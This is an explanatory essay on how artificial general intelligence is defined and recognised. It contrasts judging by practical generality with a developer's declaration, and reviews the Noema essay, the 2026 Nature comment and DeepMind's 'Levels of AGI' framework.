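# Recognising AGI by What Systems Can Do or by a Company's Announcement

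## What AGI means and the two ways of deciding that it has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, much as one person can write a letter, check a bill and learn the rules of a new game. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a fixed set of tasks, such as playing chess. Researchers and companies disagree about how wide the range of tasks has to be and how well the system has to do them, so they also disagree about whether AGI already exists.

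People have mainly used two methods to decide whether AGI has arrived. Some look at the variety of tasks that existing systems handle, while others leave it to a developer to announce AGI. The two methods can give dates that are years apart. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here. According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began to speak of an "AGI era" in September 2026, and even then its president, Greg Brockman, did not give a plain yes when asked whether this was a formal declaration.

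What counts as AGI has had practical consequences. Musser (2026) writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a contract tied Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology to the arrival of AGI until April 2026, and that the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment and added to public fears of displacement. Some government policies also mention AGI, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that how they apply could change with the definition.

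### Where the term came from

In the late 1990s the best-known successes of AI were programs that did one thing, such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Mitchell, some researchers felt that their colleagues had lost sight of the field's original goal, a broadly capable machine, and adopted "artificial general intelligence" as a name for it. They were a small group, and Ben Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, told Musser that people who talked about building real thinking machines were considered nutcases. Joanna Bryson, who also worked in AI then, remembers the term as "a pejorative" for everyone whose aims were more limited. She notes that many of those limited projects, including game-playing, later helped the whole field advance.

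The earliest known use comes from outside this group. In 1997 Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote a paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, and needed a phrase for machines that could take over from people in war and war production. Gubrud meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can work with general knowledge, and that could stand in for a person in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The systems did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. What mattered was whether they could replace people at tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. (When Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote this definition, they leave out the words "industrial or military", and with them most of Gubrud's subject.)

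Goertzel's circle arrived at the same phrase independently, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper some years after adopting the term. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book "in 2002 or so" under the provisional title *Real AI*, thought the title too controversial, and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, date the suggestion to 2001. The phrase was in use by August 2002, the date on a chapter by Voss (2002) for the book, then titled *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The book came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

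The futurist Ray Kurzweil used a rival name, "strong AI". Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it because it implied that existing systems such as Deep Blue were weak, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General intelligence" also had a useful connection to psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor, *g*, which IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that the word "general" was still a problem, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

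The group used the term mostly to mean an ability to learn. Voss glossed general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel's opening chapter of the 2007 book, contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs for a specialised area such as chess, medical diagnosis or algebra. The book's definition required a system to handle hard problems in many different settings, and to learn how to deal with kinds of problem that its builders had not prepared it for. Wang and Goertzel (2012) still described intelligence as "a general-purpose capability" and left its precise definition as a topic for the field to work on. None of these descriptions sets a level of performance that a system must reach.

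Later usage drifted in two directions. The range of tasks shrank. Early hopes for AI had included physical skills: in 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted a machine that could grease a car as well as read Shakespeare. As robots went on struggling to handle objects, Mitchell says, common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world and came to cover cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) adds a further narrowing, to the "economically valuable" part of that computer work. (The same article dates the term itself to the mid-20th century, which is decades too early, so its account of the "initial" meaning fits the old goals of AI better than the word AGI.)

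Meanwhile, people came to expect more of AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many who now talk about AGI mean superintelligence, a system well beyond any human, or a conscious machine. Someone who learned the term in 2007 and someone who learned it in 2025 could watch the same demonstration, agree on what the system did, and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

### Breadth and performance

Distinguishing breadth from performance clears up part of the confusion. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do, and performance is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models, programs that predict the next word of a text, attempted almost anything a user could put into words but did most of it badly. *Do we already have AGI?* (Todd, 2026) classes a program that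 plays poor chess as narrow and weak, Deep Blue as narrow and strong, and GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, as perhaps general and weak. The dispute about AGI concerns systems that are both general and strong, and how much of each they need to be.

Breadth and performance are separate quantities, but measuring breadth requires choosing a performance threshold first. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a Google DeepMind definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". Suppose a system attempts all of 100 tasks, beats an untrained person on 60 of them and beats a skilled professional on 10. Its breadth is 100, 60 or 10 tasks, depending on the threshold. People who say that early language models were already general have set the threshold close to "makes a recognisable attempt", while those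 who deny it have usually set it at competent human work. Much of the argument over AGI is a disagreement about where to set this threshold, which more test results will not resolve.

Todd concedes that any cut-off on either scale is arbitrary but thinks the human level is the natural place for one, because a system that could do nearly everything a person can would be less like a tool and more like an expansion of the workforce. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", meaning that there is no reason to expect intelligence to peak at humans. This is compatible with Todd's view that the economic consequences change somewhere around that level. Most definitions now in use compare the system with people, as Todd does, which raises the question of which people to compare it with.

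### From a word to a test

Suppose a school wants to know whether a pupil is "good at French". The phrase is too vague to settle a disagreement between two teachers, so the school sets a written exam with a marking scheme. The equivalent in AI research is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The school must also choose a reference group to compare the pupil with, such as classmates or adults in Paris, and a threshold, the level at which the pupil counts as good. Together, these make an operational definition, which specifies what to measure and how to interpret the result clearly enough for a stranger to apply it. For example, a pupil is good at French if they score higher on this exam than half of the final-year class.

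Both teachers will now get the same answer, but only because the school has made several choices for them. If it compares the pupil with Parisians instead of classmates, the same marks no longer count as good French. If the exam has no spoken part, a pupil who cannot hold a conversation may pass. Definitions of AGI involve the same choices, often without saying so. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three open questions in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. For example, a person with a calculator and a free afternoon is much harder to beat than the same person with neither.

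An exam score can be a weaker guide to a machine's other abilities than to a person's. When a person passes a law exam, it is fair to expect that they can do many other things lawyers do, because those abilities tend to go together in people. Mitchell objects to using human exams on AI because a machine with the same score may not have those other abilities. A benchmark result is good evidence of how well a system does tasks like those in the benchmark, but it may not show how well the system does other tasks.

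### Two meanings in circulation

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, which uses the term to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition covers work that people pay for and sets the threshold at "most" of it, but it names no benchmark and doesn't specify whether "humans" means the average person or the people who do the work for a living. This vagueness matters because OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-minded project that comes close to building AGI first. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which omits both economic work and autonomy. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive set out new principles for the company in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026),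 which kept the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI.

The other meaning is based on human cognitive ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They split cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each is worth 10% of the total score, and an AI must score 100% to count as AGI. They exclude physical skills and professional know-how, and describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

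A system could therefore be AGI on one of these definitions but not the other. A well-educated adult cannot do most skilled jobs without years of training, so a machine that only equalled such an adult would fail the Charter's test. A machine might also, in principle, outperform people at most paid work but lack one of the ten abilities, such as storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues would then score it below 100%.

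### The two standards

Someone who judges by practical generality looks at the variety of tasks a system handles when people use or test it, however it works inside. The best reason to choose this standard is that AI's effects on work, science or security come from what systems can do. A model that can do an accountant's job will affect accountants whether or not its maker calls it AGI. Outsiders can also check the evidence, since anyone with access to a system can set it a task. And people using this standard can set aside questions that may have no agreed answer, such as whether a machine understands what it writes. Gubrud did so in 1997, and Burnell and colleagues do the same by assessing what a system accomplishes and leaving open how.

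That last advantage is a drawback for researchers who think that how a system works is the essence of intelligence. Joscha Bach, another early member of the AGI community, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet to learn what it knows. On Bach's view, a system could complete a long list of tasks without being truly intelligent. The more immediate problem is that breadth comes in degrees. A count of tasks can show that this year's system is more general than last year's, but it can't establish when AGI arrived unless someone has picked a threshold.

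Under the declaration standard, AGI arrives on the date when a developer, or a body the developer has agreed to, says it has. There is a serious case for this standard, even though it can let a developer judge its own work, because contracts need a date on which obligations change. In a building contract, for example, the client and the builder agree that an architect will certify completion, and payment falls due on the certificate. They know that the certificate doesn't make the house perfect, but they would rather have a named person set the date than argue over every defect. Parties to a contract about AGI have the same need, and completion is even harder for them to agree on because experts disagree about what AGI would look like. The developer is also well placed to judge in one respect, since its staff can test a model for months before anyone outside has seen it.

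The obvious weakness of the declaration standard is that the developer has a stake in the verdict. I think Aguilera Briones handles this fairly by separating truth from independence. A criterion is not false because its author profits from it, but it is less fit to serve as a public standard, much as a safety rule would be if the regulated firm had written it. For that reason, the strongest form of the declaration standard gives the decision to a panel or certifier that both sides accept in advance.

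Practical generality concerns what counts as evidence of AGI, and declaration concerns who has the authority to decide, so the two standards compete less directly than they first appear to. Anyone who counts tasks still has to choose a threshold, and a developer who announces AGI still has to mean something by the term. If OpenAI declared AGI under its Charter definition, outsiders could check the claim job by job across the economy, but they would have no specific claim to test if it gave no definition.

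## The 2023 essay that found five kinds of generality in existing models

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in the magazine Noema on 10 October 2023, is the best-known case for judging AGI by practical generality. In it, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the language models of that year, including ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude, had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models invented citations, picked up biases from training data and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, but still expected people decades later to regard them as the first true examples of AGI.

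### From narrow systems to general ones

Early AI programs each did one kind of task. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended treatments for bacterial infections, SYSTRAN translated, and Deep Blue played chess. Later neural networks, which learn from examples, were better at perception and judgement but still did only what engineers had trained them for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count even a network trained on several tasks as narrow, because engineers chose the tasks in advance and spent much of their effort preparing labelled data for them. A user can give a language model a task that nobody had in mind during training, and the model will often do it competently. For Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, this makes a system general, even if its work has flaws.

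The essay compares the models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945, to explain how something so flawed could be general. ENIAC was slow and unreliable and had very little memory by later standards. But users could program it with sequences, loops and conditional steps, so it could do any kind of calculation, which earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer could not. ENIAC was already a general-purpose computer, even though later ones improved on it in almost every way.

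The comparison is weaker than it looks. For computers, universality has an exact definition: a universal machine can carry out any procedure that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubts that Alan Turing, who worked out this idea, would have applied it to intelligence. A slow computer with the right program still reaches the right answer, but the problem with the 2023 models was wrong answers, which extra time does not necessarily fix. A model that gets half its multiplications wrong may not be able to multiply at all.

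### The five kinds and the weight of the fifth

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig find generality of five kinds:

- **Topics.** The models learned from hundreds of gigabytes of varied text, so they can discuss anything that people have written about online.
- **Tasks.** They answer questions, summarise, translate, tell stories, handle customer support and call on other software.
- **Modalities.** These are forms of input and output. Most popular models worked with text and images, and some also took sound, video or signals from robots.
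- **Languages.** Large models converse in dozens of languages and can translate between two of them without having seen example translations for that pair.
- **Instructability.** They can take on a new task from the prompt, the text that a user gives them.

Instructability matters most to the essay's argument. It relies on what researchers call in-context learning, in which the model works from the prompt without changing its internal settings. In few-shot learning the prompt contains several worked examples, and in zero-shot learning it contains only a description. One of the essay's prompts defines "equiantonyms" as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some. A model that answers "give" and "take" has done a task that its makers almost certainly never planned. Agüera y Arcas described a larger case to the Hindustan Times, in *Google’s Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, in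 which a model was given a translation of the New Testament in a language with few written resources and began to converse in that language reasonably well.

Training data limits what a model can do in the other four kinds of generality. In-context learning extends the range to anything a user can describe, which is why the authors call it a "meta-task".

Jina AI's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Cursed, and Science Fiction Isn’t Helping*, a post on an AI company's blog, objects that on this definition AGI exists only when engineers have poor imaginations. Suppose a user tells a model trained without any examples of zebras that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and the model then picks zebras out of a set of pictures. The engineers had already trained it to recognise horses and stripes and to connect words with images, so the training covered every part of the problem. But a child who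 learns about zebras this way also already knows about horses and stripes. What matters is how far a system can go beyond the parts it knows, and testers can find that out by giving it increasingly unfamiliar tasks.

### What the list rules out

A system can have some of the five kinds of generality without the others. A translation program, for example, covers many languages and topics but does a single task. Language models gained most of the five together, through training on an enormous and varied body of text. Agüera y Arcas made a similar point to the Hindustan Times, saying that AI stopped being narrow when developers began to train models without labelled tasks. Modalities are a partial exception, because a model needs images or sound in its training to handle them well.

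The list is therefore closer to one finding described in five ways than to five findings. That doesn't count against generality, since psychologists infer the common factor *g* from abilities that are correlated in people. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using that literature. Because the five kinds of generality are so closely related, one gap in the training data can weaken a model in several of them at once. For example, a model that has seen little text in Wolof will probably know less about Senegalese farming and also give worse answers to a Wolof-speaking farmer.

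A bigger problem is that none of the five kinds sets a minimum level of performance. "Dozens of languages" could mean fluent conversation or a few stock phrases in each. The essay's only standard is in its claim that models could perform "competently" at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as the task can be posed and answered in language and the result can be measured.

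*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), a reply by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, called this claim "just obviously not so". It listed writing factual prose, understanding a full-length book and cross-examining a hostile witness as language tasks that models couldn't do competently, and added that Marcus's nine-year-old was better at multiplying five-digit numbers. Examples like these go out of date quickly. In a 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas complained that critics still cite mistakes that models made every time a year earlier and now make 1% of the time. But "competently" is still vague, because being right nine times in ten is good enough for crossword clues and dangerous for drug doses. Google DeepMind researchers proposed graded performance levels in 2023, but the original essay has none.

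Two test cases show how much depends on this: a smartphone full of apps but without a chatbot, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Brown and colleagues showed in 2020 that GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was capable of few-shot learning.

| Kind of generality | Smartphone full of apps | 2020 language model |
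|---|---|---|
| Topics | Yes, through a browser and reference apps | Yes |
| Tasks | Yes, roughly one app per task | Yes, often badly |
| Modalities | Yes: text, images, sound, touch, movement | No, text only |
| Languages | Yes, through a translation app | Yes, unevenly |
| Instructability | No, a new task needs a new app | Yes, especially with examples |

Only instructability excludes the phone. Marcus and Davis raised a similar case, the World Wide Web, which began as a way to share scientific papers and later hosted shops and much else without anyone calling it AGI. The answer is the same for both. People had to build the online shops, whereas a user only has to describe a task to a language model. (A phone does take instructions in the form of code, as ENIAC did, but then a programmer has to work out the steps.)

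Of the five kinds of generality, the 2020 model lacks only the ability to handle multiple modalities. That can't be a requirement, because LLaMA and Claude, two of the essay's four examples, also handled only text in October 2023. The only remaining basis for excluding the 2020 model is the word "competently". So either AGI had arrived by 2020, or the answer depends on an unstated performance threshold.

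Agüera y Arcas seems comfortable with an early date. In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), he writes that LaMDA, a next-word predictor that Google built in 2021, seemingly turned out to be "a real AI". He told the Poggio Lab that LaMDA was "really dumb" compared with later models but could already write a short working function, analyse a short poem and explain a joke. The Hindustan Times quotes a passage from the book that goes back further, to about 2019, when language models beat the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of whether a machine can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. These dates are consistent with a very low threshold. They also suggest that 2023 is significant only as the year two prominent researchers wrote the essay.

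### A scorecard and a flat verdict

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that general intelligence calls for "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition". They also say, without qualification, that AI has already achieved generality. They try to reconcile the two by claiming that there is a real break between narrow and general systems, and that the scorecard compares the general ones. This is a reasonable way to talk, since a parent can say that a child has learned to read and still want a school report on how well.

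The essay's discussion of metrics makes a sharp break between narrow and general systems hard to defend. The essay cites work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. On a test of only five-digit arithmetic, small models get everything wrong and models above a certain size get most answers right. If the test also includes shorter sums and gives partial credit for correct digits, scores rise gradually with model size. The essay concludes that general intelligence is continuous, but then the step from narrow to general might also be a product of coarse measurement. A test with easy instructions and partial credit might show that early models followed some new instructions a little, and give no date on which they became general.

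*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a misconception that a machine has either human-equivalent cognition or none. This is an equally good answer to people who see a model fail one logic puzzle and conclude that it cannot reason, and to people who see a model succeed and announce that the question is settled.

The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, accepts that the boundary is blurred but still holds that AGI is here, and that nobody will ever know exactly when it came. This is coherent, since we can be sure that a man is bald without knowing which hair made the difference. But it works only for a system well past the blurred region, and in 2023 the critics denied that models had got that far.

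### Tasks that language can pose and someone can score

The essay's central claim covers only tasks that can be posed and answered in language, which leaves out most physical work and much of what people do together. The authors concede that manual labour was still a major challenge for the best AI. University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* treats cooperation as the foundation of human intelligence and stresses that infants learn through touch, movement and shared attention before they reason abstractly. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), from a robotics group, also finds that fluent language is an incomplete sign of intelligence.

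Work that builds up over time also fits poorly. A nurse gets to know a ward over several weeks, which no single question and answer can capture. Agüera y Arcas accepts that models lack a proper long-term memory. He told the Poggio Lab that AI agents get round this by moving files in and out of the text they are working on, as a person with memory problems might use a notebook.

The requirement that someone can measure the result makes the claim testable, but the essay's own examples include a request for a poem about cats in the style of Hemingway, and there is no agreed way to score such a poem. In the same interview, Agüera y Arcas listed poetry and retelling stories among the tasks that had seemed far beyond machines, partly because they lack a well-defined metric. So the claim he and Norvig went on to make doesn't cover some of the evidence that impressed him most in LaMDA. It still covers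 a wide range of tasks, including a good deal of office work.

### Reasons for reluctance and kinds of objection

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give four reasons why most commentators would not acknowledge AGI. Some distrust the metrics, a distrust they call healthy because developers often tune a model closely to the questions in a law or medical exam. Others are committed to rival theories, such as the view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by logical rules. Some want to reserve intelligence for humans or living things. Others fear the economic consequences, so they let their views about what AGI ought to be affect their judgement of whether it exists.

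Of the reasons listed, only distrust of the metrics bears directly on whether the authors are right. The others are mostly about motives, and someone with a poor motive can still be correct. The list also leaves out people who tried the models, had no theory to protect and found the output too unreliable, which is a large part of what Marcus and Davis said.

The authors are more helpful when they divide criticisms into prescriptive and empirical ones. A prescriptive critic says that a system must pass the test and also work in a particular way, for example by using explicit symbols. The authors reply that passing the test should be enough, and that anyone who thinks it lets in the wrong systems should improve the test. An empirical critic predicts that a method will not succeed, and is wrong if a system using that method passes a well-made test. Saying that a real bridge has to be steel is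 a prescriptive objection, while saying that a wooden bridge will collapse under lorries is an empirical one that can be tested by driving lorries over it.

The distinction creates a problem for one of their own claims. They call a multitask system narrow because engineers planned its tasks, which is a fact about how it was built. If such a system passed every test, their reply to prescriptive critics would require them to call it general. They could avoid this problem by including unplanned tasks in the test, which would make the rule about performance, as they want.

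Joscha Bach's complaint that today's models have to take in the entire internet is partly measurable, since a tester can count how many examples a system needs to learn a new skill. Agüera y Arcas's answer, given to the Hindustan Times, is that training takes vast amounts of data, but in a prompt "a tiny amount of data goes a long way". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human in a test of unfamiliar environments. Bach still has a point about permanence, because what a model learns from a prompt is lost unless someone stores it. But the system he described to Musser would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. Most people would fail that standard, so it can't be a condition for human-level AGI.

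### Marcus's charge of victory by redefinition

In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus calls the Noema essay a "premature declaration of victory, through redefinition". His own definition, from May 2023, requires an intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He wrote it after talking to Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, and both of them approved it, as did Peter Voss. Marcus and Davis also asked Legg what he thought of the Noema essay, and took his diplomatic answer to mean that it had lowered the standard for AGI.

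The essay sets a lower bar for reliability than Marcus does. Whether that redefines AGI depends on which earlier definition one starts from. Voss's 2002 account and the 2007 book required an ability to learn but set no level of performance, and the essay's emphasis on in-context learning is fairly close to that. Gubrud's 1997 definition required machines that could replace people in industry and war, and the models of 2023 were nowhere near that.

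The charge is also easy to make against almost anyone. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus makes it against Legg for defining AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes it against Marcus, arguing that several of the ten requirements in one of his bets look more like superintelligence.

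Marcus and Davis's better argument doesn't depend on the history of the word. Nobody can say that AI has achieved "the most important parts" of AGI without knowing what all the parts are, and nobody will know that until someone has built the whole thing. They suggested that planning with a detailed, lasting model of the world might turn out to be essential, and AI models were weak at it in 2023. The ENIAC comparison has the same weakness, because engineers can say that programmability was ENIAC's decisive feature only now that they have seen what came afterwards.

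### Language as an "AGI-complete" task

By 2026 Agüera y Arcas had a simpler version of the argument. He suggested to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Developers train a language model on one narrow-looking task, predicting the next word, but doing it well takes far more than grammar. To continue the sentence "She paid for a £7.40 sandwich with a ten-pound note and got back", a model has to subtract. Other sentences require some geography or an idea of what an embarrassed person might say.

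This explains how a system trained on one task can have many abilities, and it fits the observation that most of the five kinds of generality arrived together. It also allows those abilities to grow, since a model that handles language can use other software, such as a calculator, where it is weak.

Musser raises the difficulty that language in humans is a separate faculty, since people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. He could also point out that these patients show reasoning surviving without language, whereas he claims that language brings reasoning with it. Fluent language with little behind it would be more awkward for his claim, and he and Norvig supplied an example in 2023. They warned of a "Chauncey Gardiner effect",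 after the film character whom everyone takes seriously because he looks the part. If fluency can mislead people in this way, a model's mastery of language has to be judged by whether it gets the subtraction and the geography right, and models do that to different degrees.

Agüera y Arcas has not kept to one use of the term either. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, September 2026) introduced the idea that AGI "may arrive" through societies of AI agents that can do more together than any single model. The 2023 essay held that AGI had already arrived, so the two essays are consistent only if AGI means something larger in the later one.

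### The 2026 comment in Nature

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, made the claim in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. As Johnson reports in the university's account, they don't require a system to be perfect, master every field, think as humans do or surpass them. No individual person is perfect or masters every field, and the four researchers think it unfair to ask more of a machine.

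They then describe three levels of evidence:

- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Another San Diego group found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert level requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
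- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They conclude that current models meet the first two levels, and that hardly any person meets the third. This clearly improves on the 2023 essay by giving some idea of how well a system must perform and comparing it with individual people. But they don't say how many fields a system must handle at expert level. Daily Nous quotes their view that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary" and that people can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. These examples help little with language models, the case in dispute. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's response, complains that they also switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

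Goertzel's objection is about the level of creativity. TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI* reports that he admired GPT-5 Pro but denied that it was AGI. In September 2026 he told Musser that GPT-6 Astra also lacked a creative spark, and that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. This is a surprising argument against human-level AGI, because a system that can do whatever an experienced AI researcher asks, at the researcher's own standard, has met most versions of the human level. Astra also offers more than speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which few people ever do. Goertzel might want originality beyond new proofs, but that would be close to the superhuman level.

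Nature also published replies. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote one, and in a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that benchmarks measure isolated skills and that developers can train for them, so high scores are weak evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar situations. They also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same classification. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently. They present this as a difference that matching outputs conceal, but confidence is also an output, and a test that scored it would detect the difference. By the 2023 distinction, this makes it a good empirical objection.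 They also played down AI's mathematical results as correct proofs for "isolated open problems", a description that no longer fits what models have done.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, objects to treating people and models as two black boxes. Vannacci argues that nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, whereas engineers know that a language model works by statistical prediction, which explains its behaviour without invoking intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. No machine could meet that condition once people understood how it worked, and a complete neuroscience would disqualify humans as well. Knowing the training method is also different from knowing how a trained model reaches a particular answer. Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack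 a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous raised the same issue in other ways. Tim Maudlin imagines a look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible input. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin grants that the table would be larger than the visible universe, but the example still shows that good outputs alone do not establish intelligence. This is a serious objection to Chen and colleagues, who infer intelligence from behaviour. It is a much weaker objection to using practical generality as a standard, because a table that did an accountant's job would affect accountants just as a thinking machine would.

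Daniel Story found a conflict between the comment's definition of general intelligence and its claim that intelligence doesn't require a body. The authors argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it answered every question correctly, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. But they define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, and Story counts motor control among the abilities that some of those tasks need. The authors could reply that moving a hand is not a cognitive task, but they would then have to say which tasks are cognitive. Their answer could decide whether a model that writes excellent recipes but can't cook falls short of general intelligence.

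## Two ways of scoring generality: DeepMind's levels and a cognitive test battery

The Noema essay required models to do tasks "competently" but did not define the word. A month later, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale for competence in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI". They agreed with the essay that generality is crucial, but objected that the generality of a model that can write code or do mathematics without being reliably correct is "not yet sufficiently performant".

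In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI models on ten abilities, much as a psychologist would score a person, and gave the result as a percentage. This method and DeepMind's levels can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system, mainly because they combine strong and weak results differently.

### Six principles and a grid

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier ideas of AGI, from the Turing test to the Noema essay, and drew six principles from them:

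1. Judge what a system can do, whatever process it uses. It doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious.
2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
4. Judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
5. Use tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score.
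6. Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The sixth principle leads to the levels. The team gives each system a performance level and classes it as narrow or general. The table lists the levels with some of the team's 2023 examples.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
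| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the reference group. From level 2 up, that group contains only people with the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

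A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the team judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. That made them "Emerging AGI". (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* misreports this, saying that the framework denied them any level of genuine AGI.)

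Part of the dispute about AGI is over which level on the grid a system must reach to qualify. Morris and colleagues put the Noema definition at level 1 and OpenAI's Charter definition at level 4, and thought level 2 best matched many other definitions.

The grid is much less precise about what "most" tasks means. "Levels of AGI" leaves open what share of a benchmark a system must pass and whether some tasks should be compulsory, and it doesn't propose a benchmark. It predicts that the required share will be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, which is much more than "most" usually means. It suggests that testers keep adding tasks and looking for things that people can typically do and the system can't. Testers can treat the system as general once the remaining failures are too specialised or odd to matter in practice. This is sensible advice, but two honest testers could stop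 at different points.

### Potential without deployment

The fourth principle conflicts with judging AGI by how people use it. Suppose a model can do all the legal work of a house sale, but the law requires a licensed solicitor, so nobody uses it for that. A count of its users or revenue would miss the ability. Morris and colleagues want to keep such legal, ethical and social obstacles out of the definition, so they accept a demonstration that a system can replace workers, even if it hasn't replaced any.

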